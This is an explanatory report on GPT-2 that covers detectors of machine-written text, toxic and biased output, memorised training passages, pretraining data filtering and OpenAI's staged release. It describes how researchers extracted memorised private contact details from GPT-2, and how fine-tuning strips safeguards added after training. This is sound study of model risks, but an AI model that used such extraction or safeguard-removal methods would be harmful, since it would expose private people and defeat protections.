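Larger generators were harder to detect, and larger detectors performed better. Training on the same news as the generator helped a detector more than nearly tripling its size did. The 124M Grover detector, which had this training, beat the 355M GPT-2 detector on all three sets of articles.

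These accuracies depend on having thousands of examples from the generator, which a website facing a new campaign would not have. With 16 to 256 examples from the 1.5B model, a detector did little better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised its accuracy to about 78%. A smaller model that is already public can therefore help researchers prepare to detect text from a larger one.

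OpenAI built its best detector from RoBERTa, a language model that is trained to fill gaps in text and cannot easily write it. The detector recognised text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy and did better than one built from a GPT-2 model of equal size. Zellers and colleagues had found the reverse with BERT, a similar gap-filling model, and had concluded that a generator's own family makes the best detector. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that RoBERTa benefits from reading the words on both sides of a gap, but BERT does this too, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

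The RoBERTa detector was less reliable than its headline accuracy suggests. It needed about 70 English words to reach 90% accuracy, which is longer than many social media posts. Its accuracy also depended on how its training text had been sampled. A version trained on top-k text from the 1.5B model was about 99% accurate on more top-k text but about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on text drawn from the whole vocabulary. Training on nucleus-sampled text largely solved the sampling problem, with accuracy of at least 94% for every model size and sampling method tested.

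Fine-tuning the generator lowered detection accuracy again. OpenAI used the original 1.5B model to classify texts by the probability it assigned them. This was 83 to 85% accurate on ordinary top-k samples, but 76% accurate after OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. Adelani and colleagues tested three detectors on their fake reviews and measured the equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fake reviews as it wrongly flags of real ones. It was 40.7% for Grover, 38.5% for GLTR and 23.5% for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. Combining the three lowered it only to 22.5%. Solaiman and colleagues say Grover was 97% accurate on that study's Amazon reviews, but the study's table gives an equal error rate of 43.6% for them.

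### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few texts are machine-written. Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which half the texts are machine-written, but the share on a real website may be far smaller. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and that the detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 machine-written posts, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human posts, which is 495. Of the 590 posts it flags, only about 16% are machine-written.

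In general, if r is the share of posts that are machine-written and a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flagged posts that really are machine-written is:

(r × a) / (r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a))

With r at 1%, greater accuracy changes the result considerably:

| Accuracy | Machine posts caught, of 100 | Human posts wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | Flagged posts that are machine-written |
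|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a working system for detecting generated text would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99%. When it released its RoBERTa detector in November, OpenAI said that the detector's accuracy of 95% was too low for it to be used alone.

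A detector can be useful even if it misses most machine-written text, as long as it rarely flags human writing. The Middlebury researchers found that the online version of Grover recognised only a small share of the text from their fine-tuned models, but correctly classified nearly all human text. Suppose a detector catches 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 1,000. An account with 200 machine-written posts would receive about four flags. An account with 200 human posts would receive 0.2 on average, and if the errors were independent, fewer than one such account in 10,000 would receive four or more. The errors would not be fully independent, since a person with an unusual style might set off the detector repeatedly. The flags would therefore justify examining the account more closely, but not deleting it.

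Websites can also use evidence that does not depend on the wording, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and which accounts are connected to each other. Solaiman and colleagues expected these signals to become more important as models improved, because a perfect imitation of human writing would leave nothing in the text to detect. The signals work equally well against paid human writers, whom campaigns were already using.

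Practice has since made some readers much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, asked people to judge 300 articles. The majority verdict of five readers who often wrote with language models was wrong about only one article, and was more accurate than most of the detection programs tested. It stayed accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the text or made it sound more human. However, the test used older models than those in use in 2026, and no large website could afford five practised readers for every post.

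## Harmful and private material carried over from the training text

GPT-2 could also do harm when nobody meant to misuse it. A language model learns from everything in its training text, including insults, false reports and people's phone numbers, and any of these can appear in its output. The size of the model had little effect on how often GPT-2's output was abusive, but a large effect on how much training text it copied.

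### Toxic output from harmless prompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models write abusive text. They scored the output with Perspective API, a widely used program that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

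The researchers took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, the public copy of WebText, and cut each in half. They used the first half of each as a prompt for the 124M GPT-2 model, which wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts were harmless by the same measure. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Training text | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
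|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2, 124M | WebText | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Filtered Common Crawl, expanded WebText, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |

The 48% figure is high partly because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, about 2.6% of individual continuations would be toxic, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48. The true average is higher because some prompts are riskier than others.

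The prompts were also not typical of ordinary use. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half were toxic, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Only 22% of the prompts were toxic, so at least a third of the harmless ones were the openings of toxic sentences. Even with no prompt, the model produced at least one toxic text in 33% of sets of 25.

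Model size had little effect on these results. When Gehman and colleagues compared the 124M and 355M models directly, both produced toxic text for 47% of harmless prompts, though the larger model did worse without a prompt (45% against 33%). GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and did about as badly. The original GPT is no larger than the smallest GPT-2 but produced toxic text more often. A sample of the books in its training text also contained a lot of toxic language.

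Changing the training text made a larger difference. Gehman and colleagues trained the 124M model further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, and the figure for harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on the most toxic documents raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the original 48% only to 43%, because a sentence can be abusive without them.

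All these figures depend on Perspective API, which makes mistakes. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, it agreed with the researchers' judgement 80% of the time. It also tends to give higher toxicity scores to African American English and to sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

### What Reddit's votes let in

OpenAI excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities when it built WebText. Gehman and colleagues still found that 4.3% of WebText's 8 million documents, or roughly 340,000, were toxic, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText's.

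OpenWebText includes the address of each page, so its documents can be traced to their sources. At least 212,000 of them, or 3%, were pages shared in communities that Reddit has since banned or quarantined (restricted to people who ask for access). At least 63,000 such documents were also in WebText. About 40,000 of those had appeared in The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 in WhiteRights, a banned forum.

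Gehman and colleagues also checked the news sites in OpenWebText against published ratings of their accuracy. Of the rated documents that were also in WebText, at least 12% (272,000) came from sites with low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages.

A link in a banned community can lead to an ordinary newspaper article, so these counts overstate the amount of bad writing. They also miss a lot of it, because the ratings cover only some sites and the researchers could match only 29% of the two collections. Upvotes reflect interest rather than accuracy or decency, so members of a conspiracy theory forum will upvote pages that support the theory.

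### OpenAI's tests for bias

Generated text can repeat a stereotype without being rude. To look for stereotypes, Solaiman and colleagues gave the 774M and 1.5B models openings such as "The criminal" and "God is", collected at least 100 outputs for each, and sorted them by hand. Both models usually made the criminal a man and connected God with Christianity. They described most police suspects as either white or black. In the outputs, male victims were more often shot or beaten, and female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic abuse.

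Some of these patterns resemble crime statistics. For instance, men accounted for 73% of arrests in the United States in 2017, so a model that always portrayed criminals as men would exaggerate a real difference.

Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models on gender, race or religion, but they did find one on language. Given a sentence in Bangla about eating two bananas a day, the 1.5B model produced text in Bangla or a related language more often than the 774M model, though much of its output was gibberish.

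A test this small can detect only large differences. Suppose that half of one model's outputs show a certain association. With 100 outputs from each model, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

A difference has to be about twice the standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a difference under 14 percentage points would not have been significant. OpenAI would have needed about 1,600 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The two models also differ in size by only a factor of two. The result therefore rules out a large change between 774M and 1.5B on these few phrases, but not a moderate one in either direction.

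### Passages that GPT-2 had memorised

Radford and colleagues found little sign of memorisation on average, but a model can still memorise particular passages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples with the 1.5B model and selected 1,800 that seemed likely to be copies. With OpenAI's help, they checked these against WebText and confirmed 604 memorised passages.

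Most of the 604 passages were harmless. The largest groups were news (109), log files and error reports (79), and licences and legal notices (54). But 46 contained people's names outside of news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage included the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document. Other passages had since disappeared from the web pages they came from, so GPT-2 had become one of the few places to find them.

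OpenAI collected all this text from public pages, which limits the harm. Even so, a person who posts a phone number as the contact for a software project does not expect it to appear in an unrelated text. The model also mixed real information with invented details. In one sample, it described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but blamed it on someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting.

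The count of 604 is a poor guide to how much GPT-2 had memorised in total, because Carlini and colleagues examined only a small part of its output and other prompts would have brought up other passages. They also picked the 1,800 samples for looking suspicious, so the third that turned out to be copied is not representative of GPT-2's output as a whole.

### Model size and repetition

One document in WebText happened to provide a neat experiment. It was a page on Pastebin that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues gave three GPT-2 models the standard opening of such a link and checked whether any of 10,000 continuations completed it correctly. Where a model failed, they tried again with a few more characters of the link. They reported results for thirteen links:

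| Model | Ten links that appeared 33 to 359 times | The same ten, with more characters given | Three links that appeared 8 or 17 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 355M | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.5B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whether a model reproduced a link depended on both the model's size and how often the link appeared in the training text. The largest model did not reproduce the rarer links, and the smallest needed help even with the one that appeared 359 times. OpenAI told Carlini and colleagues that GPT-2 had gone through WebText about 12 times, so a link that appeared 33 times in the dataset came up about 400 times during training.

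Thirteen links from one page are weak evidence, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, which a group of volunteers had trained on the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share memorised by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of times a passage was repeated in the training data.

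To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a text continues, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. The 1.5B GPT-2 model completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger GPT-2 models also scored barely higher than smaller ones. GPT-Neo had therefore memorised most of what it reproduced.

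### How far deduplication helps

OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from WebText, but that does not remove links repeated within one page. Google had also deduplicated its C4 collection, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding design still appeared in it 61,036 times.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that sentence and tested the effect of removing such repetition more thoroughly. One method deleted documents that were nearly the same as another, such as travel advertisements that differed only in city names. The other deleted any passage of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in another document. The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of the largest GPT-2, on the original C4 and on both deduplicated versions. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows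 the share of their tokens that belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more.

| Training text | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14. Models trained on the deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well as the original model, even though removing repeated passages had cut about 7% of the tokens.

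Copying from the training text depends on both model size and data quality, and is the clearest case of the two combining. A larger model can store more passages, and which ones it stores depends largely on how often they are repeated. A developer who enlarges a model without cleaning its text can therefore expect more copying along with better predictions. Deduplicating the text greatly reduces the copying and keeps most of the benefit of size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that, among very large models whose training text had been described in enough detail, all but two were trained on deduplicated text. GPT-3 was one of the exceptions.

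Deduplication does not completely solve the privacy problem. The deduplicated models still copied more often when the prompt came from a passage that had been common in the original C4. Models can copy some passages after only a few repetitions. Lee and colleagues add that deleting a repeated passage may delete its author's name, and that passwords and medical records should not appear in the training text even once.

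### Removing dangerous subjects before training

A developer can try to keep a model from repeating the most dangerous text by leaving that text out of the training data. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune away safeguards added after training.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. That was 8 to 9% of all documents, many of them probably harmless biology. Models trained on the filtered data then answered questions about biology that is not dangerous in itself but is closely related to such weapons. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than guessing. The study found no loss on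 general tests, including LAMBADA and the parts of MMLU that do not concern biology.

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, whereas fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect good text on the subject to be harder to get than computing time. The documents and test questions they used had cost their makers over $200,000.

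Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a summary of the relevant scientific paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such papers itself.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while its scores on MMLU, programming and prose stayed about the same. The researchers describe the drop as a 33% reduction relative to guessing. If guessing would score 25%, as on a test with four options, filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that level.

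Memorisation gets worse as models grow, but filtering also seems to work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens about medicine, rather than whole documents, from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one, and the factor was lower for smaller models.

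### When some toxic text is useful

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a drawback to filtering abuse out of training text. Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, arguing that some toxic text in the training data makes a model easier to correct. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0 to 25% of the total. They then corrected the models with several methods, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes, and DPO, which fine-tunes it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts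 from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but less toxic after correction. Li and colleagues think that it had formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which they could suppress with less effect on everything else. The benefit was greatest when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan data.

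These were small models, and the result depends on somebody applying the steering. A company that runs a model as a service can apply it for every user. When the weights are public, as GPT-2's eventually were, a user can leave the steering out and get the more toxic, uncorrected model.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering worked for biology but may backfire for abuse. They suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and that a model that has never seen them cannot easily work it out. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many sources, and seeing examples may help it avoid being rude.

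If it is right, filtering would have done little to prevent the misleading news stories OpenAI feared in 2019, since GPT-2 could learn the style of news writing from any newspaper article in WebText.

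## How the staged release worked and how quickly others reproduced the model

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published no plan for releasing the three larger models and promised only to discuss the subject again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a change from OpenAI's original position.

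*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, describes how OpenAI came to withhold GPT-2. Staff experimented with the model throughout 2018, and some people urged a senior employee not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, the same employee used it to write fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results, without picking out the best ones, to colleagues, who became more worried. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related model that listed long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected other laboratories to release such models in the usual way, and wanted to speak first.

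The decision was also partly symbolic. The employee told Shevlane that OpenAI expected much more capable models within five years and wanted researchers to get used to withholding things before doing so became important.

### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Model | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 8% | Paper, sampling code |
| May | 355M | 23% | Sample outputs from all four models, part of WebText, simple detector |
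| August | 774M | 50% | Report on the release, model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5B | 100% | Updated report, better detector |

In February OpenAI had little evidence beyond its own experiments with the model. It released the 124M model under a standard open-source licence, with a request that people use it responsibly and label its output. Shevlane doubts that this request was legally enforceable and knows of no attempt to enforce it. In April a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

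The May update defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The pauses were meant to give people time to examine each model, discuss its implications and see what happened after its release. OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed before releasing the 355M model:

- how easily different users could produce coherent text with each size of model;
- how much human work this still required;
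- how likely other groups were to reproduce and publish the models, and when;
- evidence of actual use, and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe;
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as OpenAI's own review generator;
- demand for the models for beneficial purposes;
- advice from experts and other interested parties.

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or what result would have stopped a release, so outsiders could not use the list to predict the next decision. It admitted it was still uncertain about some of the factors. The likelihood of reproduction clearly mattered for the 355M model. OpenAI believed that many organisations could already train something similar. It also thought the model was riskier than the 124M version but much less risky than the full one.

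The sample outputs let outsiders study models they could not run. OpenAI published about 250,000 texts for each model and sampling method, roughly two million in total. This was enough to train and test detectors. But misuse would most likely involve writing new prompts or fine-tuning, and researchers could not try either on the larger models.

By the time OpenAI released the 774M model on 20 August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. OpenAI concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. It also said that research on how readily people believed machine-written news had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

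When OpenAI released the 774M model, it had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review, but it had seen people use the smaller models to complete computer code, correct grammar and answer medical questions. It planned to publish the 1.5B model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model changed its mind.

OpenAI released the 1.5B model on 5 November. It said that readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than the 774M model's, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that publishing the weights would help others detect the model's output. Other groups had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that future developers would have a complete staged release to learn from. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy no longer worked, since anyone sufficiently motivated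 could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already published. The senior employee also told Shevlane that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision. Outside events therefore probably influenced the last stage as much as what OpenAI had learned from the earlier ones.

### The research partners and their contract

Between May and November, OpenAI gave a few outside groups access to the larger models. It named four:

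- Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text.
- The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre tested whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.
- The University of Oregon worked on a set of prompts for revealing the model's biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how fine-tuning affects detection, and whether a detector built for one language model works on others.

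OpenAI gave each partner the model under a legal agreement, access to a secure interface for generating text, or both. Under the agreement's main terms, which Solaiman and colleagues published, a partner could use the model only for research that OpenAI had approved, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. The partner had to report on its progress every four weeks, write a final report, and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

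These terms protected OpenAI well by limiting its liability while leaving the partner's unlimited, which is a lot to ask of a university. The right to block a paper on safety grounds also gave OpenAI some control over criticism of its model, though there is no sign it ever used this right. By November, the report included detailed results from Cornell and Middlebury but described only the plans of the other two groups.

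Solaiman and colleagues reported three difficulties with sharing models in this way. Each agreement had to be negotiated in detail, so the method could not easily extend to hundreds of researchers. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, as some genetics databases do. Each additional partner also increased the chance of a leak or a hack. Finally, they worried about fairness, because researchers who cannot afford to train a large model depend on others for access, and a company that chooses who gets it may favour people useful to its business.

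OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2 partly to slow the spread of such models, but the restrictions led some academics to build their own. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld models. The group needed to change how the model sampled text for its research on detection, but the offer did not allow this or include the weights, so the group trained Grover instead. The two Brown University students who later published a copy of GPT-2 had also wanted to study the original.

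### Grover's partial release

Zellers's group began work on Grover in April 2019 and announced it in late May. Like OpenAI, the group withheld its largest text generator, but it published the smaller ones, detectors of every size and the complete training code. OpenAI had published only the code for running GPT-2.

Researchers could get the largest generator by emailing Zellers, who told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. Someone with a plausible name and a university email address could probably have got it. Shevlane also suggests that an attacker might have been able to recover the generator from the largest public detector, which was an adapted version of it. The group released the generator publicly in September, reasoning that other large models were available by then.

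Zellers did not think Grover was dangerous, because the detectors seemed an adequate defence. He still followed OpenAI's example and withheld the model at first, partly because other researchers had objected to an immediate release. Grover's training code made GPT-2 considerably easier to copy.

### Why Connor Leahy did not publish his copy

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the 1.5B model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) says he had never used a transformer before. The project took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. Google provided most of the computing power for free through a research programme, and Leahy told Shevlane that this computing power was worth about $43,000.

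He had already published his training code, instructions for rebuilding the dataset and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M version. This model was the largest GPT-2 model publicly available at the time. The only open question was whether he would release the weights of his 1.5B model.

Leahy distrusted OpenAI's motives and thought it was hoarding information. After he contacted the company, Jack Clark and two of the GPT-2 paper's authors spoke with him for about an hour. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples from Russian disinformation about Crimea. Afterwards Leahy was better informed and more sympathetic, but still inclined to publish.

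Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system. If researchers were used to mocking or undercutting anyone who delayed a release, its developers would be under pressure to publish it before they knew it was safe. Leahy agreed, and did not want to become the well-known example of breaking the new norm. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

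By then he also knew that his copy was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* compares the perplexity of the two models:

| Test | OpenAI's 1.5B | Leahy's 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model did much worse on LAMBADA than even OpenAI's 124M model. He thought his was probably less dangerous than OpenAI's, which anyone could already download. He still withheld it because somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would have undermined his argument.

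In *the hacker learns to trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called Leahy's decision to withhold his model purely symbolic and suggested that he wanted to feel part of history. Another replied that Leahy had explained his reasons carefully and had changed his mind only after hearing a new argument. Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic. He therefore gave up little by withholding the model, and his decision is weak evidence of what someone with a better copy would have done. This does not affect Shlegeris's argument, which never depended on the model being dangerous.

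Some participants thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before publicly setting a deadline. But Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have spoken with Leahy if the announcement had been private, so the publicity led to the conversation that changed Leahy's mind.

### OpenGPT-2 and OpenWebText

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019. Two days earlier, OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet released a model of that size. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they rebuilt the training data and trained the model.

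They had to reconstruct WebText from the short description in OpenAI's paper:

1. They took links from a public archive of Reddit posts, keeping those with more than three upvotes.
2. They removed Wikipedia pages and links to files such as videos and PDFs.
3. They extracted the text with Newspaper, one of the two programs OpenAI had used, and kept only pages in English.
4. They compared documents by their five-word sequences and removed those that were too similar to another.
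5. They discarded documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

They published the result as OpenWebText, the public copy of WebText that other researchers have since used to study GPT-2's training data. The copy was inexact because OpenAI had not described its cleaning rules. For example, OpenAI's published sample of WebText contained documents as short as 40 tokens.

They adapted Grover's training code and hardly changed its settings. They estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. The whole project used about $500,000 worth because they trained ten models with different data and methods, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have trained one model for under $10,000.

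Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests. In Shevlane's comparison, their model was generally slightly worse than OpenAI's 1.5B model but better than its 774M model. Anyone could apply the 3-karma rule, and a dataset built by similar means worked nearly as well, so GPT-2's fluency evidently did not depend on an undisclosed way of cleaning its training text. Neither these results nor OpenAI's own show how much the rule itself contributed.

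They published the weights because they thought many other people could reproduce GPT-2, and because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on defences more than it slowed copying.

### CTRL, NVIDIA's model and the companies that waited

When NVIDIA announced its 8.3-billion-parameter model in August 2019, it published the training code but not the weights. According to the senior OpenAI employee Shevlane interviewed, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. It also had a commercial reason to publish the code, since anyone who used it would need many NVIDIA chips.

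Google had a similar interest, since it sold computing time on its own chips. It gave free computing power to Leahy and the Brown students, and the Grover and CTRL groups also thanked its staff for help. Gokaslan thought Google wanted more published research using its chips. He said the head of the programme was happy to help the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly. OpenAI's staged release depended on most groups being unable to afford a large model, but chip suppliers had good reasons to help those groups.

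The software company Salesforce went further than NVIDIA by releasing the weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, in September 2019. Short codes let users choose the kind of text it wrote, including text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics had called GPT-2 too hard to control to be useful for deception, but CTRL was easier to direct.

Salesforce said it had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation with members from companies, universities and campaign groups. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that only the Partnership's own staff had taken part, and that they had not recommended releasing the model. They had given Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might regret the release a year later. Salesforce answered them privately and refused to show Shevlane the answers.

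The table shows what each group did with its largest model.

| Project | Date in 2019 | Largest model | Other material published | Weights of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | May | 1.5B | Training code, smaller generators, detectors | On request, then public in September |
| Leahy | June | 1.5B | Training code, dataset instructions, smaller models | Withheld |
| NVIDIA | August | 8.3B | Training code | Withheld |
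| OpenGPT-2 | August | 1.5B | OpenWebText | Public |
| CTRL | September | 1.6B | Code | Public |

Several companies waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company strongly committed to open-source AI, trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish first after borrowing so much from OpenAI's work. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 355M-parameter model, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard did not publish a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained for work on detection.

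### What held imitators back

OpenAI withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code. Anyone without the weights also needed money for computing to train the model themselves. Some of these obstacles mattered more than others.

Withholding the dataset made the model more work to reproduce but kept little secret, since the paper explained where the pages came from. Leahy and the Brown students each built their own collection within months. Once OpenWebText was public, others could use it instead of building their own.

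The training code mattered more than the dataset, mainly because it would have revealed OpenAI's settings. Leahy estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed. He had to guess how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training and how it had joined documents together. He also used a different method of adjusting the parameters because the usual one did not fit in his chips' memory. His model failed even though he had at least as much computing power as OpenAI, while the Brown students, who copied Grover's settings, succeeded. Two projects are too few to prove that the settings caused the different results, and Zellers suspected that Leahy had also used too little text. But the two projects suggest that knowing a working method saved much trial and error.

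Most individuals could not have afforded to reproduce the model. Even the Brown students' lower estimate of $10,000 is a lot for a student or a small-time spammer, though not for a company or a government. But researchers who asked Google for help often paid very little.

Only releasing the weights removed all these obstacles at once. At four bytes per parameter, the full model fits in a file of about 6 GB. Someone with that file could generate text or fine-tune the model without collecting web pages, writing training code or paying for the original training. Withholding the file kept GPT-2 from people with few skills and little money, but only until another group published a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues also expected the staged release to affect mainly less capable misusers. They thought well-funded groups such as state agencies were most likely to have both the resources and the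 motivation to misuse GPT-2, and the staged release was least able to stop those groups.

### Time, precedent and shared norms

OpenAI wanted to give people time to study the models and to discuss when researchers should publish. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. OpenGPT-2, a near equivalent that anyone could download, appeared 27 weeks after the announcement. OpenAI withheld its own model for another 11 weeks, until November.

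Within nine months, researchers had tested how credible GPT-2's text was, fine-tuned the model on propaganda and built several detectors. Much of the outside research used the public 124M model or a model that the researchers had trained themselves, such as Grover. Evidence about the full GPT-2 came mostly from OpenAI and its partners. Releasing a small model early was therefore useful, but the benefit of waiting so long to release the larger ones is less clear. Smaller models were also an imperfect guide to larger ones, since Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on text from smaller models did worse on text from larger ones.

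It is hard to tell how much the research affected OpenAI's decisions. No finding delayed a release by a known amount, and OpenAI never said in advance what level of misuse or credibility would have been too high. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for better methods for this.

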